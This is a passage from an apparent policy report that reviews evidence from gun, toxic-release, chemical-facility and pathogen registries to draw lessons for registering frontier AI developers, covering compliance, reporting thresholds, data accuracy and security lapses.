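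The hardest choice is how to estimate what would have happened without the law. Canada's gun homicide rate peaked in 1975 and had already begun to fall before the 1977 law. Blais and colleagues had only three years of data from before that law, so the earlier trend is hard to judge. Langmann also objects that they used linear regression, which can predict a negative number of deaths, and that they left out many social factors because these were too closely correlated for the model to separate. Linteau and Blais tried to answer such criticism using Quebec data up to 2006. They ran 93 versions of the model for each type of homicide, with different combinations of factors such as unemployment, inequality and beer consumption. They found a gradual fall in killings with rifles and shotguns after the law, but no sudden drop.

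Langmann's 2020 study instead uses the difference-in-differences method. It compares gun homicides with homicides committed without guns, on the assumption that poverty or a change in policing would affect both but a gun law would affect only gun homicides. Gun homicides did not fall faster than other homicides after any of the three dates. The comparison would be misleading if something other than the law, such as a gang war, increased only gun homicides.

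Maclean's' *Murders committed with long guns have declined precipitously* reported that the rate of homicide with rifles and shotguns fell by 86 per cent between 1975 and 2006, while the handgun rate barely changed. The magazine took this as a sign that regulation works, because legal owners mostly have long guns and criminals mostly have smuggled handguns. But handguns had to be registered throughout this period, and rifles did not have to be registered until most of it had passed.

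The abolition of the registry in 2012 was a cleaner test than its creation, because it removed registration and left licensing in place. Viau-Deschênes compared homicide in Quebec, Ontario and Alberta from 1974 to 2016 and found no change in killings with long guns after the abolition. With the longer run of data, she also found no effect of the 1995 law on these killings, contrary to earlier results from her supervisor, Blais. She checked her models by testing for effects of imaginary laws in 2005, 2006 and 2007. In Ontario, the rise that seemed to follow the real law also followed the imaginary ones, so something else must have caused it.

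Her study could easily have missed a small effect, because it has only four years of data after the abolition, Quebec's records survived until 2015, and guns bought under the registry still existed after the records were gone. The 1995 law as a whole may have had some benefit, but the studies give no good reason to credit the registry with it. Linteau and Blais themselves wrote that researchers still had to separate the effect of the registry from that of the licence.

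### New Zealand's second attempt

New Zealand registered rifles and shotguns for more than sixty years. When police checked the records, they found many errors, because owners had died, or had moved or sold their guns without reporting it. The police decided that correcting the records was not worth the cost. In 1983 Parliament replaced the registration of most long guns with a licence for the owner. Viau-Deschênes found no published study of whether the change affected violence, although New Zealand was the only country besides Canada that she knew of that had withdrawn a long-gun registry.

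The decision caused a problem much later. In March 2019 a man with an ordinary firearms licence killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, and the government banned most semi-automatic guns and paid owners to hand them in. Owners handed in tens of thousands, but the police had no list of who owned these guns, so nobody could say what share remained.

New Zealand's Parliament then voted for a new registry, which opened in June 2023. Licence holders have until 2028 to register their guns, but must do so earlier if they buy or sell one. In 2025 a new coalition government reviewed the registry and decided to keep it, despite objections from the ACT party, a junior partner. Because most owners may still lawfully wait, a low count before 2028 would not show that they were refusing to register.

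### Assault-weapon registration in three US states

Some US states have banned the sale of "assault weapons", broadly semi-automatic rifles with certain military-style features, while letting people keep those they already have if they register them. Connecticut did this in 2013, after a gunman murdered 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School. By the deadline at the end of that year, state police had received about 50,000 applications. Gun industry estimates of the number of these rifles in the state ran as high as 350,000, which would mean about one in seven was registered. Even cautious estimates implied that fewer than half were registered.

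Compliance with New York's 2013 law was lower. By 2015 about 24,000 people had registered about 44,000 guns, roughly 4 per cent of the industry's estimate of around a million. The industry has a reason to exaggerate how popular these rifles are, but even if the true number were a quarter of its estimate, only 18 per cent would have been registered.

Illinois offers no estimate of the number of guns, but it knows how many people are allowed to own one because residents need a state identity card to have a gun. By the January 1, 2024 deadline, about 29,000 of 2.4 million cardholders (1.2 per cent) had declared a weapon or accessory covered by the state's 2023 law. If one cardholder in ten had something to declare, the compliance rate was about 12 per cent.

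Researchers have little evidence on whether gun registration reduces violence in the United States. RAND, a research organisation that reviews studies of gun policy and sets aside weak ones, considers the evidence inconclusive. States that register guns usually also license buyers and regulate dealers, so researchers struggle to isolate the effect of any one rule.

Webster, Vernick and Hepburn (2001) used police data from 25 US cities to compare where guns used in crime had first been sold. In cities whose states had both licensing and registration, about 34 per cent came from dealers in the same state, compared with about 73 per cent where the state had one of the two and 84 per cent where it had neither. This suggests that the combination makes it harder for criminals to get guns from local shops. But criminals in strict states could still buy guns from elsewhere, and the study did not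 measure how many guns were used in crime or how many people they killed. It also does not show how much of the difference was due to registration.

### People who would confess by registering

In *Haynes v. United States* (1968), the Supreme Court limited enforcement of a federal law requiring people to register weapons such as machine guns and sawn-off shotguns. Prosecutors had charged Miles Haynes with having an unregistered short-barrelled shotgun. The duty to register fell mainly on people who had obtained such a weapon illegally, so registering meant giving prosecutors evidence of a crime. The Court ruled that the government could not punish people in this position for failing to register, or for having an unregistered weapon, if they claimed their Fifth Amendment right not to give evidence against themselves.

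After the ruling, people with no right to have a gun could be charged with possessing it but not with failing to register it, although they were the people the public most wanted on the list. A law-abiding owner who forgot to register a gun could still go to prison for it.

Congress amended the law later that year. It put the duty to register on makers and sellers, and barred prosecutors from using registration details as evidence of an earlier or simultaneous crime. The Supreme Court upheld the new version in 1971. The privilege against self-incrimination does not protect companies, so a frontier AI developer could not use it to refuse to register.

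### Fear of confiscation

Law-abiding owners have another reason not to register, because legislators can later ban a gun while the state still has a record of who owns it. New York City required owners to register rifles and shotguns in the 1960s. In 1991 it banned some of them and wrote to the registered owners, telling them to remove the guns from the city, disable them or surrender them.

The Canadian law of 2012 addressed this fear by requiring officials to destroy the existing records, not just stop adding names. A later government could have used those records to restart the registry or enforce a ban. Destroying them made both much harder, but it also deprived the police of a resource that had taken over a decade and hundreds of millions of dollars to build.

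Connecticut and New York required owners to register their assault weapons under the same laws that banned their sale, so owners could reasonably suspect that legislators would prefer them not to have the guns at all. Owners also had little to gain by registering, since the main benefit was avoiding a penalty that they probably thought was unlikely.

### What mass non-compliance does to a registry

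If many people refuse to register, officials learn very little from finding no entry. Suppose 30 of every 100 homes contain a gun, and police look up an address before a visit. With the 88 per cent coverage that Canada's official figures suggest, about 26 of the 30 homes are on the registry, and 4 of the 74 unlisted homes, or about 5 per cent, have a gun. If only one gun in seven is registered, as in the high estimate for Connecticut, about 4 homes are on the registry, and 26 of the 96 unlisted homes, or 27 per cent, have a gun, compared with 30 per cent of all homes.

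In practice it is probably worse, because people who plan a crime, or who are not legally allowed to have a gun, are the most likely to be missing from the registry. The list then consists mostly of careful owners, and police who check it spend their time on the people least likely to cause harm.

Widespread refusal also makes the law hard to enforce. If 300,000 residents of one state are breaking a rule, prosecutors can charge only a few, and the rest learn that they are unlikely to be punished. The state can tighten the rules, offer an amnesty as Canada did in 2006, or make registration so easy that people stop objecting. Canada tried to make registration easier before its deadline by lowering fees and accepting incomplete forms, which improved coverage but made the data less accurate. In 2006 William Baker, who ran the programme, was still explaining the state of the data to a parliamentary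 committee, and he cited resistance to registration as one reason, according to openparliament.ca.

Registration in Canada worked better for new purchases than for guns people already owned. Sellers have a business to protect, and officials can require the paperwork before the buyer leaves with the gun. Owners who already had guns at home could choose not to report them, and according to Viau-Deschênes many did not. Frontier AI models are trained by a few companies that need large data centres and paying customers, so a regulator can find them much more easily than millions of gun owners. But once thousands of people have downloaded a model's weights, a duty to register every copy would depend on those people coming forward voluntarily, as Connecticut's rifle registration did.

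## The US public registry of toxic chemical releases

The Toxics Release Inventory is a public list of the toxic chemicals that US industrial plants release into the air, water and land each year. Officials can find a factory much more easily than a gun owner, and factory managers usually want to stay on good terms with officials. Plants must report their releases, but the law behind the inventory does not require them to release less, so any benefit has to come from how companies, investors, neighbours and officials react to the figures.

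### How the inventory works

In December 1984 a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate, killing an estimated 2,000 people and injuring 100,000. Soon afterwards, a pesticide leak in West Virginia hospitalized 150 people. Partly because of these accidents, Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act in 1986, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) created the Toxics Release Inventory to carry it out. This account comes from EPA's *Corporate Environmental Behavior and the Effectiveness of Government Interventions* (2004), a collection of workshop papers.

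The inventory covers manufacturing and some other industries, such as mining and power generation from coal or oil. A plant in these industries with the equivalent of at least ten full-time employees must report each listed chemical if it makes or processes more than 25,000 pounds (11 tonnes) in a year, or uses more than 10,000 pounds in some other way, such as cleaning. For chemicals of special concern, such as mercury, lead and dioxins, the thresholds range from 100 pounds down to 0.1 grams, according to the consultancy ALL4 (2026).

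These thresholds apply to the amount of a chemical a plant handles, not the amount it releases. A plant that uses 9,000 pounds of a solvent and lets all of it evaporate does not have to report, while one that uses 30,000 pounds and releases almost none does.

Plants send EPA their figures for each calendar year by the following July 1. EPA reviews the figures and publishes them for each plant, so anyone can look up a nearby factory. Companies work out the figures themselves, and many estimate their releases instead of measuring them. EPA warns that their methods vary, and it audits only a small number of reports each year.

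The inventory records releases by weight, which is a poor guide to danger. A few pounds of a highly toxic chemical that stays in the body can do more harm than tons of a milder one, and a release in Manhattan reaches more people than the same release in rural Oklahoma. EPA has since developed a model that weights releases by toxicity and exposure.

### How far reported releases have fallen

In 1988, the second year of reporting, more than 22,000 plants reported releasing nearly 5 billion pounds of chemicals, according to *Expansion of the Toxics Release Inventory Program*. For 2023, EPA counted 21,669 plants and 3.3 billion pounds of releases. The two totals cover different chemicals and industries, because EPA added 286 chemicals in 1995 and seven industries, including metal mining and electric utilities, in 1998.

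EPA (2009) made a fairer comparison by counting only the chemicals and industries whose reporting rules had stayed the same since 1988. On that basis, releases fell by 65 per cent between 1988 and 2008, from about 3 billion pounds to about 1 billion, while the number of plants reporting fell by 22 per cent.

Chemical releases fell by 54 per cent between 1998 and 2023, and by 21 per cent between 2014 and 2023, according to EPA's *New Data Shows Chemical Releases Decline While American Economy Thrives* (2025). But Borst (2025) reported in E&E News that releases rose from 3.05 billion pounds in 2021 to 3.35 billion in 2023. In January 2026, EPA's *TRI National Analysis* web page still presented the 2023 figures as the latest.

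A few industries strongly affect these long-run percentages. Total reported releases fell by 1.73 billion pounds between 2001 and 2008, but EPA explained in its 2009 analysis that much of this drop could be due to a change in how mines reported. Metal mines accounted for 95 per cent of reported arsenic releases in 2001, and the amount they reported had fallen by 82 per cent by 2008. Power plants account for about a third of the decline since 2014. Only those that burn coal or oil must report, so a utility that replaces a coal plant with a gas plant drops off the registry.

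### Whether publicity moved companies

EPA first published the figures in June 1989. *Pollution as News* (Hamilton 1995) tested whether journalists and investors learned anything new from them. Print journalists were more likely to write about a company's releases if its figures were high. Companies that reported releases lost an average of $4.1 million in share value on the day of publication.

Hamilton's method, an event study, compares a share's movement with the movement expected from the rest of the market. If a share that normally moves in step with the market stays flat on a day when the market rises by 1 per cent, that counts as a loss of 1 per cent. The method works well for a surprise on a known date, but it measures investors' expectations about profits. Investors may have feared lawsuits, clean-up bills or new regulations, in which case the fall in share prices depended partly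 on other laws.

Konar and Cohen (1997), in *Information as Regulation*, found that the companies whose shares fell most on the day the registry data were published later cut their reported emissions by more than other companies in their industries.

This is good evidence that publicity influenced managers, but there are other possible explanations. Companies with unexpectedly high figures may have had more releases to cut and cheaper ways to cut them. Reported figures could also have fallen without any real reduction in releases. Congress's auditors thought the early reports were inaccurate, so a company that had overestimated its releases in the first year could report lower ones later by calculating more carefully.

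Investors have not always reacted the same way since. Their responses differed among three highly polluting industries, according to *The informational value of Toxics Release Inventory performance* (2013).

Local publicity may also matter. Campa (2012), in *Press and Leaks*, studied 25,523 plants between 1998 and 2009 and found that plants with more newspapers nearby received more coverage of their emissions and reported lower emissions. In EPA's 2004 collection, Kraft, Abel and Stephan compared states using reports from 11,353 plants between 1991 and 1997. States with more conservation group members had a higher ratio of plants that cut their releases to plants that increased them. But places with many newspapers or conservationists may also have stricter regulators, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference publicity caused.

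All of these studies of emissions rely on what companies reported, so they cannot show whether less pollution reached the air.

### Comparing the reports with air monitors

EPA also measures the concentration of some chemicals in the air. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared these measurements with the air emissions that plants reported. The large drops in reported emissions did not always come with similar drops in the measured concentrations.

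A mismatch does not prove that a plant misreported, because a monitor also picks up chemicals from traffic, small businesses and distant factories, and the weather affects its readings. De Marchi and Hamilton therefore used a second test, which checks the numbers themselves for signs that they were made up.

Benford's law describes a pattern in many sets of numbers that range from very small to very large, such as town populations. About 30 per cent of the numbers begin with 1, about 18 per cent with 2, and so on down to fewer than 5 per cent with 9. Guessed or invented figures rarely follow this pattern, so a departure from it is a warning sign. For lead and nitric acid, the monitors' readings followed the pattern but the plants' reports did not, which suggests that plants were not reporting those emissions accurately.

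The test can catch guesswork and rounding, but it can miss consistent understatement. If every plant reported exactly half of its true emissions, for example, the first digits would still follow Benford's law.

Reporting may have improved since the early years. Zahran, Iverson and colleagues (2014), in *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved*, applied Benford's law to lead reports from before and after a rule change and found that the reports had become more accurate, which they describe as a puzzle.

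Physical measurements can also show how much of a chemical people breathe, which the inventory leaves out. In August 2026 the Environmental Integrity Project (2026), a campaign group, worked with university and industry scientists to measure ethylene oxide, a cancer-causing gas, at three homes in Port Neches and Groves, Texas. The five-day averages were 172, 75 and 50 parts per trillion. EPA's upper limit for acceptable lifetime cancer risk corresponds to 11 parts per trillion, so the readings were about 4 to 16 times that level.

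Five days of measurements in one summer cannot establish a lifetime's exposure, and the project aimed to estimate health risks, not to check any plant's report. But its methods would suit such a check. At one home, the team also measured the gas continuously with three instruments, each using a different technique, and the results were similar to those from the air samples.

### Dropping below the reporting threshold

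A plant can also stop reporting a chemical while still releasing it, by cutting its use to just below the reporting threshold. The inventory then no longer has a figure for it. In this invented example, two plants use a solvent for cleaning, so the 10,000-pound threshold applies.

| Pounds a year | Used, year 1 | Released, year 1 | Used, year 2 | Released, year 2 | Reported release, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
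| Plant A | 12,000 | 5,000 | 9,600 | 4,000 | none |
| Plant B | 50,000 | 20,000 | 37,500 | 15,000 | 15,000 |
| Total | 62,000 | 25,000 | 47,100 | 19,000 | 15,000 |

Reported releases fall by 10,000 pounds, but actual releases fall by only 6,000. Plant A still releases the other 4,000 pounds, which account for 40 per cent of the reported reduction. It cut its releases by a fifth, but in the data it appears to have stopped polluting altogether.

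Bennear (2008), in *What do we really know?*, used data reported under a Massachusetts law to estimate the most that plants could still be releasing after they fell below the reporting threshold for a chemical. Massachusetts requires plants to report how much of each chemical they use as well as how much they release. Its form also has an optional question asking why they have stopped reporting a chemical. This information allowed her to identify plants that had fallen below the threshold but still used the chemical.

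In an earlier version of the study, published under the name Lori Snyder in EPA's 2004 collection, she found that up to 40 per cent of the fall in reported releases in Massachusetts could be an artefact of the reporting threshold. The national figure could be higher or lower, because Massachusetts has a different mix of industries and, for many chemicals, a lower threshold than the federal one.

Comparisons between plants are even less reliable. In the example, a plant that uses 10,500 pounds of solvent and releases 1,000 would look dirtier than plant A in year 2, although plant A releases four times as much. When Bennear sorted Massachusetts plants into four equal groups by releases, she found that up to 45 per cent of the rankings could be wrong. Campaigners and state agencies use the inventory to publish lists of the worst polluters, which have the same problem.

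The Massachusetts example also suggests a partial remedy for frontier developers stopping training just short of a compute threshold. A registry could require developers that have registered once to keep reporting their training compute and to explain why any later models fall below the threshold.

### Whether non-reporters were ignorant or evasive

In 1991 the General Accounting Office, the congressional auditor, estimated that about a third of the plants covered by the law had failed to report in its first years. By that estimate, the registry missed thousands of plants, though its coverage was still better than most US states achieved with assault weapon registries.

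Brehm and Hamilton (1996), in *Noncompliance in Environmental Reporting*, asked whether such plants were hiding their pollution or did not know the rules. They studied Minnesota plants in 1991. Regulators know only about the violators they catch, who may differ from the rest, so the researchers used a statistical model that jointly estimated whether the law covered a plant, whether the plant broke it, and whether anyone noticed the violation.

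Factors linked to not knowing about the law, such as being a small plant, explained violations better than factors linked to having something to hide. Violators also tended to release or transfer only small amounts of toxic chemicals. The missing third of plants therefore probably accounts for much less than a third of the total pounds, though these plants may matter a lot to people living next to them.

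If most companies that fail to report don't know the rules, officials can improve coverage cheaply by informing them, and heavy fines would mostly fall on companies that made an honest mistake. Many gun owners in Connecticut and New York, by contrast, probably knew about the law and chose not to register. However, the evidence from Minnesota covers only one early year, which is a narrow basis for a general rule, and companies that hide their releases well are hard to detect with any model.

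Few frontier developers could plausibly claim not to have heard of a registration law. Smaller companies that adapt someone else's model would be more likely not to know about it, if a registry covered them.

### Disclosure without a duty to cut emissions

Researchers cannot easily say how much of the fall in releases the inventory caused. No national record of toxic releases existed before it, so they do not know whether releases were already falling. They also cannot compare plants that had to report with similar plants that did not, because there are no figures for the second group. The difference-in-differences method needs both the earlier trend and the comparison group.

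Other laws were also pushing companies to pollute less. Bui's *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions* linked oil refineries' reported releases to census data on each plant. She concluded that publicity may have contributed to the refineries' cuts, but that the cuts may also have been a side effect of older limits on other pollutants. Equipment installed to meet a limit on one gas can also capture toxic chemicals.

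Companies gave similar explanations in a survey that Kraft and his colleagues describe. Plants most often said they had reduced their releases to comply with regulations and to protect employees' health. Kraft and his colleagues suggest that disclosure might work considerably less well without environmental regulation behind it. Most of the fall in reported releases came in the inventory's first five years, perhaps because companies made the cheapest cuts first or because they corrected poor early estimates.

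Drinking water is a contrasting case because suppliers already had legal limits to meet. From the late 1990s, US water suppliers had to give customers an annual report on contaminants and violations. Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The impacts of the "right to know"*, studied 517 water systems in Massachusetts between 1990 and 2003 and found that larger suppliers, which had to mail the report to every customer, cut their violations by 30 to 44 per cent. Customers received the report without looking for it, and it showed whether the supplier of their own drinking water had broken a rule.

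The chemical inventory lists releases in pounds, and readers have to work out what the numbers mean. A public registry of frontier models would be even harder to interpret, since few people can judge whether a model's training compute or its score on a biology test should worry them. Investors and business customers might still react, as investors did in 1989, and a developer might change its behaviour to avoid bad publicity, but it might also change how it runs or describes its tests. To check, officials would need an equivalent of an air monitor, such as direct access to the model or to the records of the data centre where it was trained.

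## The US registry of high-risk chemical facilities

From 2007 to 2023, the US Department of Homeland Security kept a confidential registry of sites that held dangerous chemicals, alongside the government's public Toxics Release Inventory. The registry was part of the department's Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards programme and was meant to help officials find places where terrorists might steal or release chemicals. The department could also make the most dangerous sites improve their security, until Congress let the law behind the programme expire.

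### From a list of chemicals to an inspection

In 1995 a domestic terrorist killed 168 people in Oklahoma City with a bomb made from ammonium nitrate fertiliser and fuel oil. In 2006 Congress told the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to regulate security at high-risk chemical sites. *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2015), a report by Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes how the system worked.

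DHS listed 322 chemicals and set a threshold for each. The threshold for butane, which could catch fire if released, was 10,000 pounds (4.5 tonnes). For oxygen difluoride, which a thief could use as a weapon, it was 15 pounds. A site that held the threshold amount of a listed chemical or more, even briefly, had 60 days to file a report, according to *CFATS Rulemaking* by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of DHS that later ran the programme. The duty applied to universities, food factories and warehouses as well as chemical plants. Water works, military sites and nuclear plants were exempt, and DHS postponed the deadline for farms indefinitely.

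Sites reported their name, their location, and the types and quantities of chemicals they held through an online survey called the Top-Screen. DHS software then estimated the harm if terrorists released the chemicals on site, stole them to use elsewhere, or tampered with a shipment so that it gave off toxic gas in a city. The software placed sites that looked high-risk in one of four tiers. The other 80 per cent had no further duties. By 2015 about 37,000 sites had filed, and DHS rated about 2,900 of them high-risk.

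High-risk sites then had to assess their own weak points, and DHS used the assessment to set their final tier. Next, the sites wrote security plans to meet 18 standards, which covered areas such as fences, site access and cybersecurity. Sites could choose their own measures if DHS agreed they were good enough. Inspectors visited before DHS approved a plan, and again later to check whether the site had carried it out. A site that ignored an order to fix a problem could be fined up to $25,000 a day or closed.

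This was a simple registry for most sites, but it was closer to a licence for the riskiest ones, because DHS had to approve their plans and could shut the sites down.

Only authorised people could see the details of a site's security. The secrecy also kept information from officials who could have used it. In 2014 DHS was not sharing its data with the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the workplace safety regulator, although DHS officials knew of nothing that prevented this. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2018) urged DHS to share information with first responders, such as firefighters.

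### The explosion in West, Texas

On April 17, 2013, a fire at a fertiliser depot in the town of West, Texas, detonated about 30 tons of ammonium nitrate. The explosion killed at least 14 people, injured more than 200 and damaged or destroyed nearly 200 homes, according to GAO's *Chemical Safety* (2014). The company had told the state in 2012 that it held 270 tons, but it had not filed a Top-Screen with DHS.

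The filing threshold for ammonium nitrate fertiliser was 2,000 pounds, but DHS counted only fertiliser in transportable containers, such as bags and tank cars, because it was worried about theft. Officials did not visit the site after the explosion and don't know how the company had stored its stock, so they cannot say whether it should have filed.

Filing might not have prevented the explosion. DHS's rules were meant to stop attackers, but West needed safer storage. The main federal rules on preventing chemical accidents, from EPA and OSHA, did not cover ammonium nitrate. OSHA had storage rules for it, mostly unchanged since 1971, but they allowed wooden buildings. OSHA officials told GAO they would struggle to plan inspections without a list of sites. DHS had a list of 1,345 sites with ammonium nitrate, and Texas had a separate one that included West.

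### Finding missing sites by matching lists

DHS began comparing its registry with other agencies' records. In 2013 it used EPA data to identify about 3,300 sites that might have failed to file, and wrote to them. GAO's 2015 audit reports the results.

| What DHS learned | Sites |
|---|---|
| The site had already filed | 1,571 |
| The site had to file, and did so after the letter | 1,056 |
| The site said the rules did not cover it | 361 |
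| The site had closed, changed hands, not replied, or not yet filed for another reason | 374 |

Nearly half the letters went to sites already on the registry. DHS and EPA recorded sites differently, so staff had to compare the two lists by hand in spreadsheets and missed many matches. A company may also give different names or addresses to different agencies, or draw a site's boundary differently.

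DHS rated only 24 of the 1,056 late filers (2.3 per cent) high-risk, with 44 still under review, compared with about 8 per cent of all filers. Even if all 44 had turned out to be high-risk, the late filers would have been less likely than average to be high-risk, much like the Minnesota plants that failed to report toxic releases. Officials doubted that such searches were worth the effort, but the letters did uncover 24 high-risk sites that DHS had not known about. The search could not have found a site like West, because the EPA database that DHS used did not cover ammonium nitrate.

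GAO compared DHS's registry with state records on ammonium nitrate. In Texas, three lists together contained 189 sites, of which 52 had filed with DHS and only 17 were on all three lists. In Alabama, 91 sites had filed with DHS or the state. Of these, 71 had filed with DHS, 57 with the state, and 37 with both.

The overlap between two lists can be used to estimate how many sites are on neither. Alabama's list of 57 sites included 37 of the 71 known to DHS, or 52 per cent. If it also included 52 per cent of all sites, the total would be 57 ÷ 0.52, or about 109, which would leave about 18 on neither list. This assumes that being on one list does not make a site more or less likely to be on the other. That is probably wrong here, because the state exempted fertiliser shops that sold directly to farmers, while DHS exempted the farms themselves. The estimate could be too high or too low.

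The different rules also mean that a site missing from DHS's list may have done nothing wrong. After the explosion, DHS compared its registry with Texas's records and wrote to 106 sites there. Many replied that they had no ammonium nitrate or did not have to file.

DHS depended on other authorities to share their lists. It asked all 50 states, but only 14 responded. Some of the others were unwilling to share, and some told DHS to look up the public records itself. Officials could check a registry of frontier developers by hand because it would be short, but they would still need a second list to compare it with, such as a list of large data centres' customers.

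### Wrong distances

A site with a toxic chemical calculated its own "Distance of Concern", the radius within which a cloud of the chemical could kill or seriously injure people after a short exposure. DHS relied on this figure to estimate how many people an attack might kill.

GAO took a random sample of filings, used the chemicals and quantities each site had reported to recalculate the distance, and compared the results. Its central estimate was that 4,173 of 7,749 sites with a toxic chemical (54 per cent) had reported the wrong distance. The low end of its range was more than 2,700 of about 6,400 sites (44 per cent).

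By the central estimate, about 2,400 sites had understated the distance, and the others presumably overstated it. A site trying to escape regulation would have no reason to make itself look more dangerous, so many of the errors were probably honest. One cause may have been that EPA and DHS used the same online calculator differently. EPA's accident rules let a site count walls and drains that would contain a spill, but DHS was planning for deliberate releases and told sites to leave them out. A site that copied its EPA figure would have understated the distance.

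The errors could be large. One site with more than 200,000 pounds of ammonia reported a distance of 0.9 miles when it should have been at least 2.4, so the area at risk was about seven times as large as it appeared.

DHS had the data to repeat the calculation, but it checked only the filings of sites it had already rated high-risk. If a site understated its distance by enough that it was not rated high-risk, DHS would not check its filing.

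DHS reran its risk software on GAO's sample and found one site that might have belonged on the high-risk list. From that case, GAO estimated that 85 sites nationwide were in the wrong category, with a plausible range from 2 to 543. DHS replied that 85 was a tiny share of 37,000 filers. But the high-risk list had only about 2,900 sites, so 85 missing sites would equal 3 per cent of the list, and 543 would equal 19 per cent. DHS agreed to design a new Top-Screen that would calculate the distance from the quantities, and GAO found that by 2018 DHS had a process for verifying what sites reported.

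### Years of waiting for approval

DHS collected the first filings much faster than it could act on them. In April 2013, about 3,120 security plans were waiting for review, and DHS was approving 30 to 40 a month. GAO estimated that clearing the backlog would take seven to nine years. DHS then simplified its reviews, gave inspectors a larger role and reached 80 to 100 approvals a month. By April 2015, the backlog had fallen to 929 sites, which would take another 9 to 12 months to clear. GAO later reported that the backlog was gone.

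Inspectors did not begin checking whether sites had carried out their approved plans until September 2013, six years after the programme began. Of the first 69 sites with a completed inspection report, 34 had missed a deadline for at least one security measure. DHS fined none of the 34 and gave them between three weeks and a year more to comply. Officials said that working with companies was more productive than punishing them. Years later, companies told GAO that they could discuss their weak points candidly with their agency contacts because they did not fear penalties.

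DHS's main performance measure overstated how much the programme had improved security. It counted planned measures as complete once their deadlines had passed, even if inspectors later found that sites had not carried them out, and it included security that sites already had. In 2023, Bulk Transporter's *Congress allows Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards to expire* repeated a DHS claim that sites had increased their security measures by almost 60 per cent. Even if accurate, that figure does not show how much harder an attack became, and in 2018 GAO was still urging DHS to measure the reduction in vulnerability. Attacks on chemical sites are too rare for anyone to detect a fall in their number.

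### Leaving the high-risk list

Between January 2013 and April 2015, the number of sites with a final high-risk tier fell from about 3,500 to about 2,900. DHS officials told GAO that the roughly 600 sites that dropped out no longer counted as high-risk. Some had got rid of their chemicals. DHS tracked how many sites dropped out for reasons like this but left the figure out of its annual performance report. The drop is weak evidence that the programme made sites safer, because the 600 could also include sites that closed or that DHS reassessed and rated differently.

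When a site replaces a toxic gas with a harmless substitute, the programme has reduced the risk more than a fence would have, because there is nothing left to steal or release. Keeping stock just below the threshold does much less. A warehouse that cuts its fertiliser from 2,100 pounds to 1,900 leaves a thief almost as much to take. A company might also spread the same stock across several sites or take smaller deliveries more often, which would put more chemicals on the road.

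Dropping below a threshold is still more likely to reduce harm in this registry than in the Toxics Release Inventory, because DHS's thresholds mostly applied to the amount of a chemical on site, and that amount limits what an attacker could steal or release. Fertiliser was an exception, because a dealer could leave the registry by emptying bags into a storage bin without reducing its stock. Officials could tell real improvements from avoidance by asking each site that left the registry what had happened to its chemicals, as Massachusetts did with plants that stopped reporting.

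### The 2024 intrusion

From January 23 to 26, 2024, an intruder had access to part of the online system through which sites filed their reports. The intruder installed a hidden program on an Ivanti remote-access device and used the program several times over two days, according to an official notice quoted by Security Affairs. Investigators found no sign that the intruder got beyond the device or copied any data.

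However, they could not rule out that the intruder had seen sensitive files. In a letter to companies on June 20, CISA (2024) listed what the intruder might have seen, including Top-Screens, assessments of sites' weak points, security plans, user accounts and details of people the government had checked for terrorist links. It also wrote to people whose personal details were at risk. The Record's *CISA confirms hackers may have accessed data from chemical facilities* noted that Recorded Future News had first reported the attack in March and that CISA had taken two systems offline.

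The registry put the weak points of thousands of sites in one system, so an attacker did not have to study each site separately. The agency that ran the system also advises other organisations on cybersecurity. The programme had lost its legal authority six months earlier, so officials were still storing the files but no longer using them for inspections. Canada avoided this problem when it closed its long-gun registry by ordering officials to destroy the records.

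An AI registry would be a similar target if it described how developers protect their models' weights, but a list of companies and contact people would be much less useful to a thief.

### How the programme lost its authority

Congress had to renew the programme every few years. In July 2023 the House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 to extend it for two years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023). On July 26 a motion to take up the bill failed in the Senate, which then went into recess. Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky had objected that such rules favour big businesses by making it harder for new companies to enter the market, the Portland Press Herald reported. The law expired on July 28.

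The chemical industry's main trade groups wanted the programme renewed. This fits Paul's argument, since large companies had already paid for their security, but the groups also had a practical reason. Only the government can check workers against its terrorist watchlist, and companies lost those checks when the programme ended. A manager at Brenntag, a large distributor, told Quartz that his company would keep its security plans but that firms under more financial pressure might not.

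CISA could no longer require sites to report chemicals, allow inspections or follow their security plans, according to its *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) Guidance and Policy Documents*. It could only encourage them to keep their security in place. The watchlist checks also stopped. They had covered about 500,000 people and found 13 on the watchlist, according to GAO's *Chemical Security*, published in September 2026. The government spent about $500,000 a year on the checks for about eight years, or roughly $300,000 for each match. Being on the watchlist does not prove that someone was planning an attack, and no one knows how many people the checks discouraged from applying for jobs at these sites.

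By September 2026 Congress had not restored the programme. CISA offers voluntary help through its ChemLock scheme but has cut most of its site visits. Its chemical security staff fell from 214 in September 2024 to 52 a year later. GAO recommended that CISA find a way for companies to have workers checked voluntarily, but DHS refused, citing legal, privacy and resource problems.

CISA has not assessed how the lapse affected security, and such a study would now be difficult. Officials stopped collecting data on sites when the law expired. GAO tried to use the older records of inspections and violations, but found them unreliable because CISA no longer maintained them well enough.

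## The US registry of laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens

US laboratories that hold any of about 60 listed germs and toxins, including anthrax, Ebola and ricin, must register with the federal government. Many registrants are universities and research institutes, whose scientists can switch to an unlisted germ if the rules become too burdensome. This makes the registry the closest available test of whether registration has a chilling effect, meaning that it leads scientists to give up useful research.

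### From three vials of plague to a national registry

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with microbiology training and ties to a white supremacist group, ordered three vials of plague bacteria by phone. He had sent the supplier a false letterhead that made his home look like a laboratory. No law prohibited him from owning plague bacteria, so he eventually pleaded guilty to wire fraud. This account comes from Morse (2015, in *Pathogen Security*), who co-chaired the government committee that designed the first rules.

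Congress responded in 1996 with a law requiring a list of the most dangerous pathogens, known as select agents. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, ran the scheme. Its rules covered only laboratories that sent or received a listed agent (CDC, 1996).

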